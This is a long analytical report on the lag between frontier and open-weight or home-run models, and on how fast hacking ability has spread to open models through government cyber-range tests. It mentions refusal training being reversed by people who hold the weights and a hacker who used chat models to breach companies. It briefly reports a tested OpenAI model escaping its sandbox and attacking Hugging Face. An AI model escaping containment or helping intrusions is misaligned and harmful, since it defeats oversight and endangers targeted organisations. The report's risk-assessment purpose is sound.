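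In July 2026, the blogger solresol estimated a similar range by adding 4 to 8 months for the frontier's abilities to reach open models and another 10 to 20 for them to reach a gaming PC, a total of 14 to 28 months. Solresol allows about a year more for an office desktop without a good graphics card. These are personal guesses, and solresol admits to a terrible record as a forecaster. As an example, solresol says gaming PCs can now run Gemma 4 31B, which is better than GPT-4o. Gemma 4 came out 23 months after GPT-4o, but Gemma 3 27B had passed GPT-4o on LM Arena after only ten. Comparing today's best home model with an old frontier model that it beats gives only an upper limit on the lag, since an earlier home model may already have passed the old one.

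The forecast lag for the next generation is also close to two years. In a 2026 conference talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a single RTX 5090 could run a model as capable as GLM-5.2, a large open model from Z.ai, by late 2027. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, places GLM-5.2 roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from March 2026. Osman's prediction, which he calls conservative, therefore implies a lag of about 21 months.

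Epoch AI's method is better for finding how far a home model typically lags the frontier on a given day, while the forum's is better for guessing when an impressive new frontier capability will reach home computers.

### How far behind are the largest open models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days between the first time a public closed model reached the same score and the open model's release. The scores come from an Artificial Analysis index that keeps a common scale over time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on September 1, 2026. Its weights came out on November 4, a lag of 64 days. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 175 days behind at its release on December 1. Earlier, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, was 71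 days behind.

These figures understate the usual lag because they measure it on the day of release. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. By December 3, K3.1 Pro's lag had reached 93 days. K3.1 Pro came out 100 days after K3, so if no other open model beat K3 in the meantime, the lag grew from 95 days to 195, averaging 145 days (nearly five months), before it fell to 64.

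Epoch AI's newer estimate covers every day from January to late May 2026 instead of only release dates. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, up from three in an earlier study that ended in October 2025. The test is generous to open models because it counts one as caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5% of the simulated versions of the data. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be higher outright, the lag was six months.

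Public tests also make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. *How far behind are open models* (2026), by Håvard Tveit Ihle and others, uses 17 benchmarks, eight of them private so that developers can't easily train on the questions. It measures how long open models took to reach each score threshold, usually set every 5%, after a closed model first passed it. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

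The private figure may be somewhat too high. Testers who want to protect their questions often run open models through outside providers, whose versions sometimes work slightly worse. OpenAI also had access to some of the questions in one private test, FrontierMath, which could have helped closed models reach thresholds early. But Ihle and colleagues speculate that the gap in real work is even larger, because closed companies have more customers to learn from.

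If small models lost as much on private tests as large ones do, Epoch AI's seven-month lag for a gaming card would become about 13 months. This calculation is crude, but the result is close to the 12.4 months on LM Arena and the ten or more months from the 2026 scores.

Analysts disagree on whether the gap is growing. Ihle and colleagues find that it was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since. yaroslavvb finds that it was largest in December 2024, at 9.8 months, and has since shrunk to between 2 and 3.5 months. Both are probably right about their own data. The December peak is the time it took for DeepSeek-V3 to match Claude 3 Opus. Less than a month later, DeepSeek released R1, which reasons before it answers and was only 4.3 months behind OpenAI's first reasoning model. Whether the gap has grown depends largely on whether the comparison starts from V3 or R1.

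The choice of test has a similar effect. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* assigns benchmarks to eras, and an open model can catch up on one era's tests just as the frontier moves on to something else. The length of task a model can complete is probably the better measure for recent models, because companies now sell them mainly as agents. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) fits a curve to METR's measurements of the length of task that models finish half the time, and puts open models 4.4 months behind. At the closed models' rate of progress, that gap means closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. Claude Opus 4.6 could handle tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours, so an open model 4.4 months behind could handle tasks of about seven hours.

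Mozilla promotes open-source software, and METR had tested few open models. A commenter on Ihle and colleagues' analysis noted that the last Chinese model METR had tested was a November 2025 version of Kimi K2. It could handle 58-minute tasks, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than eight months older.

| Estimate | Models compared with the frontier | Basis | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
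| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Fit on one gaming card | Trend lines on four tests | 6–12 |
| r/LocalLLaMA chart, July 2026 | Run at home | Famous generations | 17–37 |
| solresol, July 2026 | Run on a gaming PC | Personal judgement | 14–28 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open, any size | Many tests combined | 4, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Open, any size | Public tests | 4–6 |
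| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Open, any size | Private tests | 8–10 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open, any size | Length of task | 4.4 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Open, any size | One combined index | 3 |

Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the usual lag at 6 to 18 months, longer than any measured lag for large models. The estimate is an experienced observer's overall judgement and may reflect qualities that benchmarks miss.

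Extrapolating a trend in the gap has also failed once here. In mid-2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extended a line through the lags on one index and found that they would reach zero on that date. Doubleword had doubts about the result and repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

### From release day to a working copy at home

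Home computers lag behind the frontier partly because users must wait for software that can run a model after its weights come out. The releases of LLaMA in 2023 and of Gemma 4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 2026 show how long the wait lasts.

Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023, but gave the weights only to approved researchers. *LLaMA Timeline* (Manson), which reproduces a leaked Google document, dates the public leak of the weights to March 3. By early on March 11, Willison (2023) had the smallest version running on a MacBook with the new llama.cpp, from a 4 GB file. *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (Willison, 2023) reports that on March 12 Artem Andreenko ran it on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer with 4 GB of memory, at ten seconds per token.

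A reliable run is harder to date. LLaMA could continue a text but had not been trained to follow instructions, so it was awkward to use as an assistant. On March 13, ten days after the leak, Stanford researchers announced Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that they had trained on 52,000 examples of instructions for less than $600. They said it behaved much like one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models.

Google released Gemma 4 on April 2, 2026. People could run it at home within days, but early versions crashed or produced garbled text. On April 8, Unsloth replaced some of its files to fix a bug in the KV cache, and users had to download them again, according to AI Productivity's *Unsloth Pushes Updated Gemma 4 GGUFs*. A day later Gerganov approved a change from pwilkin (2026), in *vocab*, to the tokenizer, the code that splits text into tokens. pwilkin called it "Yet Another Tokenizer Fix". *Gemma 4 Now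 Runs Stable on Llama.cpp After Key Bug Fixes*, from the same small news site, reports that the known stability problems were then gone. If that is right, home users could run the model reliably about a week after its release.

DeepSeek V4 Flash was harder, with 284 billion weights, 13 billion of them active, and files from DeepSeek that take up 160 GB (Willison, 2026, *DeepSeek V4*). Server programs supported the V4 models from the first day, April 24, 2026. The newsletter AINews passed on reports from that week of compressed copies running on Macs with 256 GB of memory. An early GGUF file, teamblobfish's *DeepSeek V4 Flash GGUF*, worked only with a modified copy of llama.cpp.

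By May 11 the programmer known as antirez, who created the Redis database, had shrunk the model further and published an 81 GB version. This had looked difficult, because DeepSeek had already stored most of the weights at 4 bits, and longform.social's *DeepSeek V4 GGUF Status* described anything smaller as unlikely to give usable output. The 81 GB version stores most of the experts at about 2 bits and the more sensitive parts at 8. antirez also wrote a program, ds4, just for this model. According to a daily.dev summary, ds4 generated 26 tokens a second on a MacBook and worked with coding agents. antirez credits llama.cpp, saying ds4 "would not exist" without it.

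The standard llama.cpp took much longer to support V4 Flash. Its support was still experimental in June, according to Techyon's *DeepSeek V4 Flash Integration Begins in llama.cpp via Pull Request #24162*, which is a weak source. In *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-GGUF*, sokann later made a file with the finished code and thanked the developer fairydreaming for it.

| Step | LLaMA, 2023 | Gemma 4, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash, 2026 |
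|---|---|---|---|
| Weights available to anyone | March 3 (leak) | April 2 | April 24 |
| First converted file | By March 11 | Before April 8 | Within weeks, for a modified llama.cpp |
| First run on a home computer | By March 11 (day 8) | Before April 8 (day 6) | Same week on a 256 GB Mac; by May 11 (day 17) on a 128 GB laptop |
| First reliable run | March 13 at the earliest (day 10) | About April 9 (day 7) | By May 11 in ds4; June or later in llama.cpp |

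Software for running new models on home computers doesn't arrive much faster than it did in 2023, but the models have become much more complicated. The wait for software is also short compared with the rest of the lag. After GPT-3, home users waited 33 months for a model that was as good and small enough to run at home, then about a week for a program to run it.

Models that run on home computers have improved mainly because laboratories fit more ability into the same amount of memory. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, tracks the best open model that could run on the most expensive MacBook Pro on sale, at intervals of about six months. That laptop had 128 GB of memory throughout. The best model's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. The article calls this a doubling every 10.7 months, but a model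 that scores 20 isn't necessarily twice as able as one that scores 10.

The series also wrongly falls from 16 in October 2024 to 14 in March 2025, although the earlier model was still available. By then people could also run reasoning models such as QwQ-32B, which scored 48 on an older version of the index, compared with 25 for a Qwen model of the same size without reasoning. The improvement was therefore smoother than the article implies. For owners of gaming cards, the most relevant result is from Qwen3.6 27B, which scored 46, one point less than V4 Flash, with a file of only 15 GB.

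### Buying the cards or renting the model

Models that score one point apart on an index can differ greatly in practical use. *Are local LLMs worth it?* (Hegghammer, 2026) describes two years of trying to rely on a home model. Thomas Hegghammer, an academic, wanted to save money and to process sensitive material, including jihadist propaganda, without sending it to a company. In 2024 he spent £1,500 on two used RTX 3090s, with 48 GB of memory in total. By October 2026 the best model they could run at a good speed was Qwen 3.8 27B.

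Hegghammer thinks this model is stronger than any ChatGPT model from before 2025, which puts it less than two years behind. He estimates that it could do about 70% of the tasks he uses agents for, but he can't always tell in advance which ones, so he is reluctant to use it for anything important or urgent. In his experience, the gap grew when agents became common in late 2025, because weak models struggle to use tools. An agent may need dozens of correct steps in a row, so small differences in reliability per step compound. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 50 steps without a mistake about 61% of the time, compared with about 22% for a model that gets each step right 97% of the time.

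He now mostly rents large open models from companies that run them in data centres. He estimates that these models are 3 to 6 months behind the flagships, which is consistent with the measurements above. The one he uses most, a small DeepSeek model, costs $0.26 per task in Artificial Analysis's tests, compared with $7.63 for Claude Fable. A machine to run the largest open models would cost him £30,000 to £40,000.

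At those prices, the two cards cost as much as roughly 7,500 rented tasks, before electricity. Someone who runs 20 tasks a day would reach that in about a year, so owning the cards can be reasonable for work that the smaller model can do. Hegghammer still uses his to check 3,000 files of notes for formatting errors and broken links. But the rented model can do much more, and he can switch to a better one when one comes out.

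Expensive Apple computers are a middle option. In a post on the cost of hardware, antirez reports running DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, on a Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory. The model reads a prompt at 150 tokens a second and writes at 10 to 13, which antirez calls usable for some purposes. At that speed, an agent would take more than three minutes to read a 30,000-token file before writing anything.

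One commenter on Ihle and colleagues' analysis had access to Claude Opus 4.6 but sometimes chose the smaller Qwen3.6 27B for programming. Qwen automated the boring parts, and its limits forced the commenter to keep understanding the code. For tasks like this, a model that is good enough stays useful however much frontier models improve.

Privacy is the usual argument for owning the hardware, and Hegghammer accepts that running a model on one's own machine is the most secure option. He still trusts his taxes, emails and diary to a European provider that promises not to keep any data. However, a provider can refuse a customer or block certain requests.

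Renting a whole server by the hour falls in between, because the customer installs the model and decides what it does. The person who first tested GrEarl's copy of Kimi K3 rented one. Someone who wants a capable model without a model company's supervision doesn't have to wait for it to fit on a gaming card, so the relevant lag is that of the large open models, which is shorter.

In *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), Epoch AI draws a stronger conclusion from its home estimate. It describes models that run on a personal computer as accessible to billions of people, and expects any frontier ability to be widely available without restrictions in less than a year. "Billions" is an exaggeration, since the estimate assumed a card that cost up to $2,500 and most people have nothing comparable. The one-year forecast holds for the large open models on most of the measurements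 above, but for home computers a year looks like the optimistic end of the range.

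## How fast have dangerous abilities spread through open models?

A company that runs a model for its customers can log their requests, block dangerous ones, ban people who misuse the model and withdraw it. If it publishes the weights, it permanently loses these powers over the copies people download, because it can't recall them. The only safeguard that stays with the weights is the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, and people who have the weights can often reverse that training, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, is a government body that tests advanced models.

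Open models also have benefits. Users can keep their data private, adapt a model to their own work and rely on a version that no provider can change or retire. Some safety research, including some of AISI's, also requires access to the weights.

How much the loss of control matters depends on what the published models can do. Testers have measured hacking ability far more thoroughly than any other dangerous ability.

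### What the hacking tests measured

AISI tests hacking in two ways. Its narrow tasks each cover one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. AISI used 70 of them for its July results. A technical person with limited security experience could typically do 18, while 25 need one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years and 8 need an expert. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

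AISI's other tests are cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model is given initial access and must then carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

The best open model at the time was GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. On the narrow tasks it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the ranges it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in its unpublished tests of open models from January to September 2025.

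AISI acknowledges that its range results are weaker evidence than its narrow-task results, because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls on a range because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, matched a closed model five months older on the narrow tasks, but on the range "The Last Ones" it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best hacking model even when it was new.

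Another approach is to measure tasks by how long they take people. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, summarises a study in which ten professional hackers helped estimate times for 291 tasks. By this measure, GLM-5, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, was 5.7 months behind the closed models, which is within AISI's range.

All these comparisons used models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had seen. After a jump like that, an open model four months behind can be much less capable than frontier models.

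UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 in July. On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, so the other nine reached only about step 15 on average. The two best closed models completed it in six and seven runs out of ten.

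The two institutes still concluded from this one success that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it access. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete this range, in April. K3, an open model, did it less than four months later, though much less reliably.

The institutes also used ExploitBench, which gives a model a known flaw and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. It covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and gives partial credit for intermediate stages. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. The leading models reached the final stage, running the attacker's own code on the target, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 did not reach it for any.

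The institutes switched off the US models' safeguards for these tests, but K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The results therefore compare the models' abilities. The gap between what a criminal could get from K3 and from a closed model with its safeguards on would be smaller.

*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, reaches a similar conclusion from tests on a copy of K3 that the firm ran itself. K3 was the first open model that Irregular had seen solve any of its multi-stage attack scenarios. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on them, and closed models began solving some in early 2026. K3 solved none of the open-ended problems on real software, and Irregular thinks it is held back more by unreliability over long tasks than by gaps in basic knowledge.

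### Why the estimates differ

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models were 6 to 7 months behind on hacking, a slightly longer gap than AISI's estimate. Epoch AI's index combines several hacking tests, and the best open model on it was Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. The choice of tests may explain part of the difference between the two estimates. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* points out that the best models were already close to the maximum score on many older hacking tests, which hid the differences between them. On newer tests, the best models score further below the maximum.

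According to scores given by the programmer jyn, the open model GLM-5.3 slightly beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one benchmark but trailed it by a wide margin on another. On CyberGym, where models reproduce old flaws from a description and the source code, GLM-5.3 came first with 84.5% and Sol scored 83.6%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, Sol 78.5% and OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra 100%. Z.ai and OpenAI disagree about the exact numbers, but the 24-point gap between GLM-5.3 and Sol is too large for that to explain.

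In December, UK AISI published results for Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new cyber ranges with better defences. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (UK AISI, 2026) describes it as the first open model to reach the level of Mythos 5, which dates from June. Most of the detailed figures below come from a news report, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026), which agrees with AISI's summary on the main result. Each attempt could use up to 200 million tokens.

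| Range | Defences | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Antivirus on every machine, weak login methods off | 3 of 10 runs completed, step 20 of 23 on average | 2 of 10 completed, step 19 on average |
| Doing Life Advanced | Also up-to-date software; the attack starts from outside | 1 of 10 completed | None completed, step 21 of 23 at best |
| Zero Energy | No planted route and no known weakness | None of 12 completed | None of 12 completed |

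Ten runs are too few to rank models this close. If a model succeeds three times in ten, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so K3.1 Pro might be better than Mythos 5 or clearly worse. The test can show only that K3.1 Pro is not far behind Mythos 5, whereas K3 was far behind in July.

The test also left out exploit-writing, which was K3's weakest skill and which Moonshot deliberately reduced in K3.1 Pro before publishing the model, according to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The lag could therefore be longer on ExploitBench than the roughly five months on these ranges.

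| Test | Open model | Closed models it matched | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, unpublished tests | Releases of January to September 2025 | Not named | 6–10 |
| Timed tasks, reported by Clark | GLM-5 | Closed models' trend | 5.7 |
| UK AISI, narrow tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| UK AISI, ranges, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 |
| Epoch AI, combined index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Frontier at an earlier date | 6–7 |
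| UK AISI, new ranges, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | 4.5, or about 5 until the weights came out |

The lag between closed and open models has been fairly steady since the start of 2026, but the abilities reaching open models have grown a great deal. Closed models have also improved again. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, broke into the hardest network in every run they completed, which GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI expects open models to reach the current closed frontier during 2027.

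### How realistic are the simulated networks?

AISI's ranges have no active defenders, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. In "The Last Ones" and both versions of Doing Life, the designers also built in a working attack route. The networks have no cloud services, which most real companies use. A model that completes one of these ranges could therefore fail against a company whose security staff notice the attack in the first hour.

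Other features of the tests probably make open models look weaker than they are. AISI didn't try to tune its set-up to get the best from each open model, and it thinks this led to slight underestimates. An attacker can also try many targets. If each attempt succeeds 10% of the time, as K3's did, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

Real companies would be harder or easier targets than the range, so this is only an illustration, but a low success rate is much less reassuring when attempts are cheap. In July AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. In December each successful run with K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, each success on Doing Life cost about $140, including the failed runs.

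### Which of these models run at home?

The models with the best hacking results are far too large for an ordinary computer, and the small ones have hardly any results.

| Model | What it needs | Evidence of hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3 32B, Gemma 4 31B | One gaming card | Recognised a flaw in a piece of code that testers had picked out |
| GLM 5.3-flash | A machine costing about $5,000 to $15,000 | None direct; the larger GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench |
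| DeepSeek V4 Pro | A Mac with 512 GB of memory, slowly | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 on "The Last Ones" |
| GLM-5.2 | Eight H200 data-centre cards | Step 11 of 32 on average |
| Kimi K3 | At least eight B300 cards in vLLM | Step 17 of 32, one full success in ten |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | About the same as K3 | Level with Mythos 5 on three ranges |

GLM 5.3-flash, from September, is the most interesting of these for home users. jyn cites a test in which it generated about 20 tokens a second on a graphics card costing around $6,000, and expects about 30 from a new Mac Studio with 256 GB of memory. Someone has also published a modified copy that supposedly no longer refuses harmful requests. jyn concludes that almost anyone with some savings can now run a capable hacking model day and night. But that conclusion relies on the flash version hacking nearly as well as the full GLM-5.3, which jyn admits is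 a guess. jyn also concedes that the modified copy may be less capable and that people may still have to do much of the work of turning a flaw into an attack.

Speed is another obstacle for home machines. One run on "The Last Ones" can use up to 100 million tokens. At 30 tokens a second, a machine would need 39 days to write that many. A real run would take much less time, because most of an agent's tokens are text it reads, often repeatedly, and a program can cache that text. But it would still take far longer than in a data centre, where the same run costs $46 or less.

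So far, strong hacking ability has spread through rented hardware. For people who rent a server, the only extra wait for K3.1 Pro was the two weeks between its release and the publication of its weights. If hacking follows the general pattern for home computers, a model as good as Mythos 5 would fit on a gaming card between mid-2027 and mid-2028. These dates are an extrapolation, because testers don't seem to have run small or heavily compressed models on the ranges.

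### Did small models already have Mythos's abilities?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. It reported that the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and it restricted access to selected organisations. Within two days, Stanislav Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that much of this ability was already available in small, cheap models that anyone could download. Fort works at AISLE, which sells AI systems for finding and fixing security flaws.

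AISLE extracted the code containing flaws that Anthropic had publicised and gave it to a set of mostly open models in a single request. All eight models spotted a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including gpt-oss-20b, which has only 3.6 billion active weights and runs on a home computer. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was much harder to detect. Only gpt-oss-120b worked out the whole chain of reasoning, while Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly, misclassified the OpenBSD code as safe. AISLE concluded that no model is best at all security tasks, and that the system around the model matters more than the model.

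The test left out the hard part of the search, which is finding the right piece of code in a huge operating system. AISLE had already picked out that piece and described its surroundings. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the EA Forum and LessWrong, makes this its main objection and adds that the models got hints. Fort himself describes finding the right code as a separate stage and says the test did not show small models discovering and exploiting flaws from start to finish.

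A reader soon found another weakness by giving gpt-oss-20b the repaired FreeBSD code, in which the model still reported a flaw. AISLE then ran six models on the repaired code three times each. Only gpt-oss-120b was right every time, and overall the models wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs.

False alarms matter much more in a search than in a test on one function. Suppose one function in a thousand has a serious flaw, and a model catches every flaw but also raises an alarm on 10% of the sound functions. Someone would have to check about 100 false alarms for each real flaw. AISLE argues that a good system filters these out, and it has found more than 180 confirmed flaws in over 30 projects. But it used a range of models for that work, including Anthropic's, so this doesn't show that small open models would have been enough. AISLE also sells the system, which gives it a commercial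 interest in finding that the system matters most. To its credit, it published the full transcripts and the embarrassing result on the repaired code.

The security writer Bruce Schneier accepted AISLE's finding but drew a narrower conclusion. He argued that defenders have an advantage for now because they only need to find a flaw, which is easier than turning it into an attack. In *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, he expected this advantage to shrink as stronger models became public. He slightly overstated AISLE's result by writing that the company had replicated Anthropic's discoveries.

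Later tests support Schneier's distinction and his forecast. AISLE asked its models how to get around an obstacle that Mythos had overcome in the FreeBSD attack. They suggested other approaches, some plausible, but nobody tested whether these worked. In July, K3 completed none of the 41 attacks on ExploitBench. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. A published fix shows where the flaw was, so this was easier than starting from nothing. Even so, open models could do only part of what Mythos did in April, and about half a year later one could write working attacks on a major browser.

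### What attackers have actually done

The clearest official account of AI-assisted attacks is *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published on November 24, 2026. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes its explanation that attackers were combining hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The frameworks, which developers wrote for authorised testing, let a model operate security tools by itself. One was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission.

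The attacks were mostly fast and unsophisticated. They exploited no new kinds of weakness, used tools that attackers already had, and were easy for defenders to detect. The NCSC thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Still, several took services offline and others left attackers with a foothold inside a network, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*.

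This fits the tests well, since the ranges open models can complete also have many familiar weaknesses and nobody monitoring them for signs of an attack. But it doesn't show how much of the rise is due to open models. The NCSC doesn't give the number of attacks or separate those that used open models from those that used resold access to closed ones. Some of these attacks would have happened even if nobody had published model weights.

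The same agency's annual review had been more cautious three weeks earlier. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software makers were fixing far more flaws than before, but experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more of them. Both statements can be true if attackers are mostly using AI to exploit old weaknesses faster, and not yet to exploit the newly discovered ones.

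### Does unlogged use matter?

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that attackers could already use closed models by creating fake accounts and coaxing the models into helping. But the company running the model kept a record, so an investigator could later learn the attackers' methods, goals and targets. Saxe thinks this risk deterred many of them from using AI agents seriously. GLM-5.2 removed that risk in June, because it was the first open model that many people found good enough for long tasks, and a group can run it privately on eight cards. He expects criminals to start selling one another access to open models, as they already do with malware and stolen passwords.

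Tom Uren, who writes a security newsletter published by the policy site Lawfare, puts less weight on safeguards. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a lone hacker who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker had little skill and gave vague instructions, and the models worked out the rest. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Uren says this is because legitimate security testing and crime look the same to anyone who doesn't know the user's intentions.

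This case counts against the strongest version of Saxe's argument. Logging didn't deter the hacker, and researchers identified him because he had left his files, including his CV, on a hacked server. But we can't tell from one case how many others were deterred, because they leave no trace, which also makes Saxe's claim hard to test. One of his readers wondered why criminals had not already started using DeepSeek's V4 models, and guessed that large models are hard to set up and that outside providers may monitor their customers too.

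Uren also claims that the same hacker could now get the same results with Qwen 3.6, a model that runs at home, but no test backs this up. A newer Qwen model managed most but not all of Hegghammer's agent tasks, which suggests that Qwen 3.6 might work on the easiest victims and fail more often on the others. Uren is more careful about open models in general, which he thinks speed up experts' work but can't yet run whole campaigns alone. That was a fair summary in June, but since K3.1 Pro it looks out of date for small networks.

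The security researcher Thomas Ptacek makes a stronger claim than either of them. In July, a model that OpenAI was testing escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and attacked Hugging Face. Ptacek, quoted in Willison (2026), believed that an open model from 2025 could have done the same and could hack into most networks, given software built for the purpose.

Irregular's results make this doubtful for attacks with no human help, since no publicly evaluated model had solved any of its scenarios by the end of 2025. But Irregular's scenarios may be harder than most real networks, and AISI chose not to tune its set-up for open models, so Ptacek may still be partly right. If he is, much of the danger depends on the frameworks that people build around models, so a measured lag between models is a weaker guide to when attacks will become common.

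Saxe and Uren also differ on what to do. Saxe wants defenders to have the best models, even if some attackers get them too, while Uren wants governments to focus on securing their own and companies' systems. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July attack, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that such defences can protect many others. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, replies in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The NCSC's finding that basic precautions stop nearly all current attacks supports Uren's approach in the short term, but it is weak evidence about attacks on well-defended networks, which only the newest closed models have managed in tests.

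### Biology

There is much less public evidence on biological risks from open models. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 found that its safeguards block fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the US comparison models. It also found that GLM-5.2 may be more resistant to attempts to trick it than other Chinese open models. Neither result shows how much the model would help someone do harm, and resistance to trickery offers little protection when users can retrain the model.

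We can't use the hacking lags to estimate how fast other dangerous abilities have spread. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its tests, and CAISI's comparison covers refusals, not knowledge or skill. Hacking is also unusually easy to measure, because a simulated network records whether an attack worked. A comparable test in biology would need people in a laboratory.

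## How much slower would the spread be without the hobbyists?

Before someone can use an open model's hacking abilities, a laboratory has to publish the weights, a program has to support them, and a machine needs enough memory to hold them. Hobbyists help with the program and with fitting models into less memory. Estimating how much time that saves requires an account of how abilities spread. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the most useful one.

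### The access effect and the performance effect

Their model concerns the cost of training. A developer's money buys arithmetic, and the arithmetic buys performance:

computation = money × operations per dollar

performance = f(computation)

Better chips perform more operations per dollar, and better algorithms produce a better model from the same computation. Both make a given level of performance cheaper, so more people can reach it, which the paper calls the access effect. Both also increase the performance that a given budget buys, which it calls the performance effect. As a result, the biggest spenders usually reach new abilities first.

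As efficiency improves, a large AI company is the first to be able to afford to train a model with some new ability, followed by a smaller firm and finally an individual. By then the company has moved on to something better, so an ability can spread to everyone without the leaders losing their lead. The exception is a task with a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leaders have almost nothing left to gain and everyone else catches up.

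Pilz and colleagues cite measurements for both kinds of progress. The performance that a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every 24 months. Better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, every nine months. Rates of halving add up:

1/24 + 1/9 = 0.153 halvings a month, or one halving every 6.5 months

Prices are consistent with this. The cost of training such a classifier fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, halving about 7.6 times in four years, or once every 6.3 months.

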